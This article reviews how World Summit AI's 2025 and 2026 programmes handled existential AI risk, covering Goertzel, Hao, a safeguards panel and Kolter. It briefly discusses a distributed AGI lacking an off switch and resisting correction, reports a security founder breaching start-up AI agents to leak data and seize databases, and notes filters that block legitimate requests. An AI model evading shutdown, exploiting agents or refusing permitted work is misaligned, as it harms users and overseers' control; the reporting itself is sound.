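World Summit AI's *AI Visionaries take the stage* lists Marcus and Ben Goertzel as well, but the three men had separate sessions in the programme. Marcus was to speak on the first morning, in a session called "Gary Marcus has run out of polite ways to say I told you so". Its abstract combined his old criticism of language models with a darker forecast, that "AI dystopia is now the default". Goertzel, an AI researcher who helped popularise the term AGI, had the last slot of the event. He proposed to build AGI on open-source software and blockchains, outside the control of big technology companies and governments.

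Goertzel's plan addresses the fear that one company will own AGI, but Russell would have had plenty to object to. Distributing a system among many owners does not correct a bad objective. It could even make correction harder, since a system that runs on thousands of independent computers has no single off switch. Goertzel could reply that a single owner is no safer, because that owner may refuse to turn the system off. They had no chance to debate this at the summit. The only session labelled a debate was between the heads of two quantum technology companies, on whether quantum computing would end AI or accelerate it.

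### Karen Hao on the empires of AI

Karen Hao, the journalist who wrote *Empire of AI*, a book about OpenAI, was the first headliner at Amsterdam on 8 October 2025. World Summit AI includes her talk among the presentations that speakers allowed it to publish. The organiser gave away signed copies of the book in the morning break. Speakers from Google Cloud and Amazon's cloud business were also scheduled before the break.

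Hao's abstract in the World Summit AI programme listed benefits that people expect from AI, such as better healthcare and education and a faster move to renewable energy. She wrote that many of these come from older kinds of machine learning and have nothing to do with today's generative models. She argued that Silicon Valley, led by OpenAI, has nonetheless persuaded people that generative AI and AGI are the key to progress and abundance. She said this story "cloaks what's happening beneath the surface", where a few companies are accumulating the wealth and power of empires. She considered this a threat to democracy that people could still reverse.

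Hao's argument is an incomplete reply to the case for existential risk. Companies may promote the idea of AGI because it makes them richer, and they may also succeed in building it. Their motives are a good reason to check their forecasts, but don't make those forecasts false. To answer Russell or Bengio, Hao would need to show either that AGI is out of reach or that people could control it, and her abstract does neither. Her point about older models is also open to challenge. In the same programme, the machine learning researcher Max Welling explained how his company uses generative models to design new materials, and a founder of the biotechnology company Cradle described AI that designs proteins in weeks instead of years.

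Hao asked instead who gains from AI and who has a say in it. The answer also matters to people worried about existential risk. If a handful of companies are racing each other and no government can stop them, they are less likely to delay a product over a safety concern. Bengio had included concentrated power among the dangers in 2024 and 2025.

The two views conflict over remedies. Someone who fears proliferation will want to restrict powerful models to a few supervised developers, but Hao sees those developers as the problem. Breaking up their power could mean more laboratories, more open models and less secrecy, which would help outsiders hold companies to account but leave dangerous systems in more hands. Slower development might satisfy both sides, though it would have been difficult to propose to an audience that had come to buy and sell AI.

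### Safeguards on the Amsterdam programme

World Summit AI scheduled a headline panel called "Guardians of Tomorrow" to begin forty minutes after Hao started. The panellists were Wallach, Nicol Turner Lee of the Brookings Institution, and Mona de Boer, who leads work on the EU's AI Act at the accountancy firm PwC. They were to discuss how countries, businesses and communities could create lasting safeguards, drawing on international assessments and on the new national AI safety institutes, government bodies that test advanced models for dangerous abilities. The abstract called for "safety by design", meaning that developers should build safety in from the start rather than add it after something goes wrong.

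Russell has asked for much the same thing since 2019. But the panel was also meant to move "beyond technical fixes", and no adequate technical fix for superintelligent AI exists yet. Regulators cannot require proof that a superintelligent system will accept correction until someone knows how to produce that proof. In the meantime, an institution worried about that risk could limit what developers build, but the abstract does not mention this option and presents safety as a way to "enable innovation, creativity and prosperity".

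None of the abstracts in the two-day programme mentions extinction, although several use words that risk advocates made familiar. A panel on frontier models asked how developers could align them with human values. Another, with speakers from H&M, Expedia, SAP and the software company Intercom, warned that problems of "trust, safety, and control grow exponentially" as companies adopt agents. Its members were to discuss how to "ensure agent behaviour aligns with human goals". Bengio had addressed the same subject in Montréal, but this panel was concerned with the goals of businesses such as retailers and travel companies. A manager from Lila Sciences, a start-up that had just raised $235 million, was to explain its plan for a commercial "scientific superintelligence" that runs laboratory experiments.

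A panel on safety and security covered attacks, poisoned data and insecure design. The founder of Casco, a security company, gave the most concrete evidence when he described breaking into seven of 16 publicly accessible AI agents made by start-ups, each within 30 minutes. His team could leak user data, run their own code and take over databases. These are ordinary security failures that don't require superintelligence, but they matter to the argument about existential risk because a company that cannot keep strangers out of its agents is unlikely to contain a much more capable one.

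Neither the 2025 programmes nor BetaKit's reports from Montréal mention an audience vote on extinction.

### The 2026 anniversary edition

The tenth-anniversary edition was scheduled for 7 and 8 October 2026 in Amsterdam, according to I amsterdam, the city's visitor site. In March, World Summit AI's marketing email *Andy, Meet the Minds Defining What’s Next in AI* opened by promising that the future of AI was "being debated, built and challenged on stage". World Summit AI's *First Look* (2026) announced the first session titles in May. One session, "Who shapes AI's destiny? Power, control and responsibility", was about how leading laboratories, regulators and defence organisations were competing to set the rules for agents. Others covered humanoid robots, national AI infrastructure, and whether relying on AI makes people worse at thinking.

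The speaker with the most direct responsibility for safety was Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University. World Summit AI's *2026 speakers* notes that he sits on OpenAI's board and chairs its Safety and Security Committee, which can delay the release of a model. He is also chief scientist of Gray Swan, a company that tests and secures AI systems. Most people who had discussed existential risk at the summit could only advise or warn, but the audience could ask Kolter what evidence would make him stop a release and whether he had ever done so.

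The line-up also included Marcus, although the organiser's biography of him was out of date and announced a book due in autumn 2019. Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament now at Stanford, has argued that technology companies have taken over powers that belong to democratic governments, a concern similar to Hao's. No account of what Kolter, Marcus or Schaake said on stage has surfaced, and it is unclear whether any of them shared a session.

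Before the event, World Summit AI published two interviews with Audrey Tang, Taiwan's cyber ambassador, under titles asking who controls AI. Daniel Eriksson, who runs the administration of Meta's Oversight Board, worried that AI systems can distort public debate when they refuse requests without explanation or apply rules that ignore local culture. Risk advocates seldom discuss this drawback of safeguards. A filter strict enough to block every dangerous request will also block legitimate ones, and the company that sets it decides what people can ask.

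Editions in the other locations are harder to trace. By April 2026 the organiser was advertising the 2027 Montréal edition (World Summit AI, *2027 Speakers*), and it has since set the dates as 7 and 8 April. It is unclear whether Montréal had an edition in 2026. The organiser's home page lists Doha and San Francisco without dates.

Amsterdam's city government was the official host partner for 2026, and its statement on the World Summit AI home page is unusually sceptical for a conference sponsor. The city views AI as "intensive automation rather than (super) human intelligence" and uses it where it benefits residents. This is a sensible policy for choosing municipal software, but it does not settle whether AI is dangerous. Russell's argument applies to automation too, because a machine that pursues the wrong objective hard enough is a threat whether or not anyone calls it intelligent.
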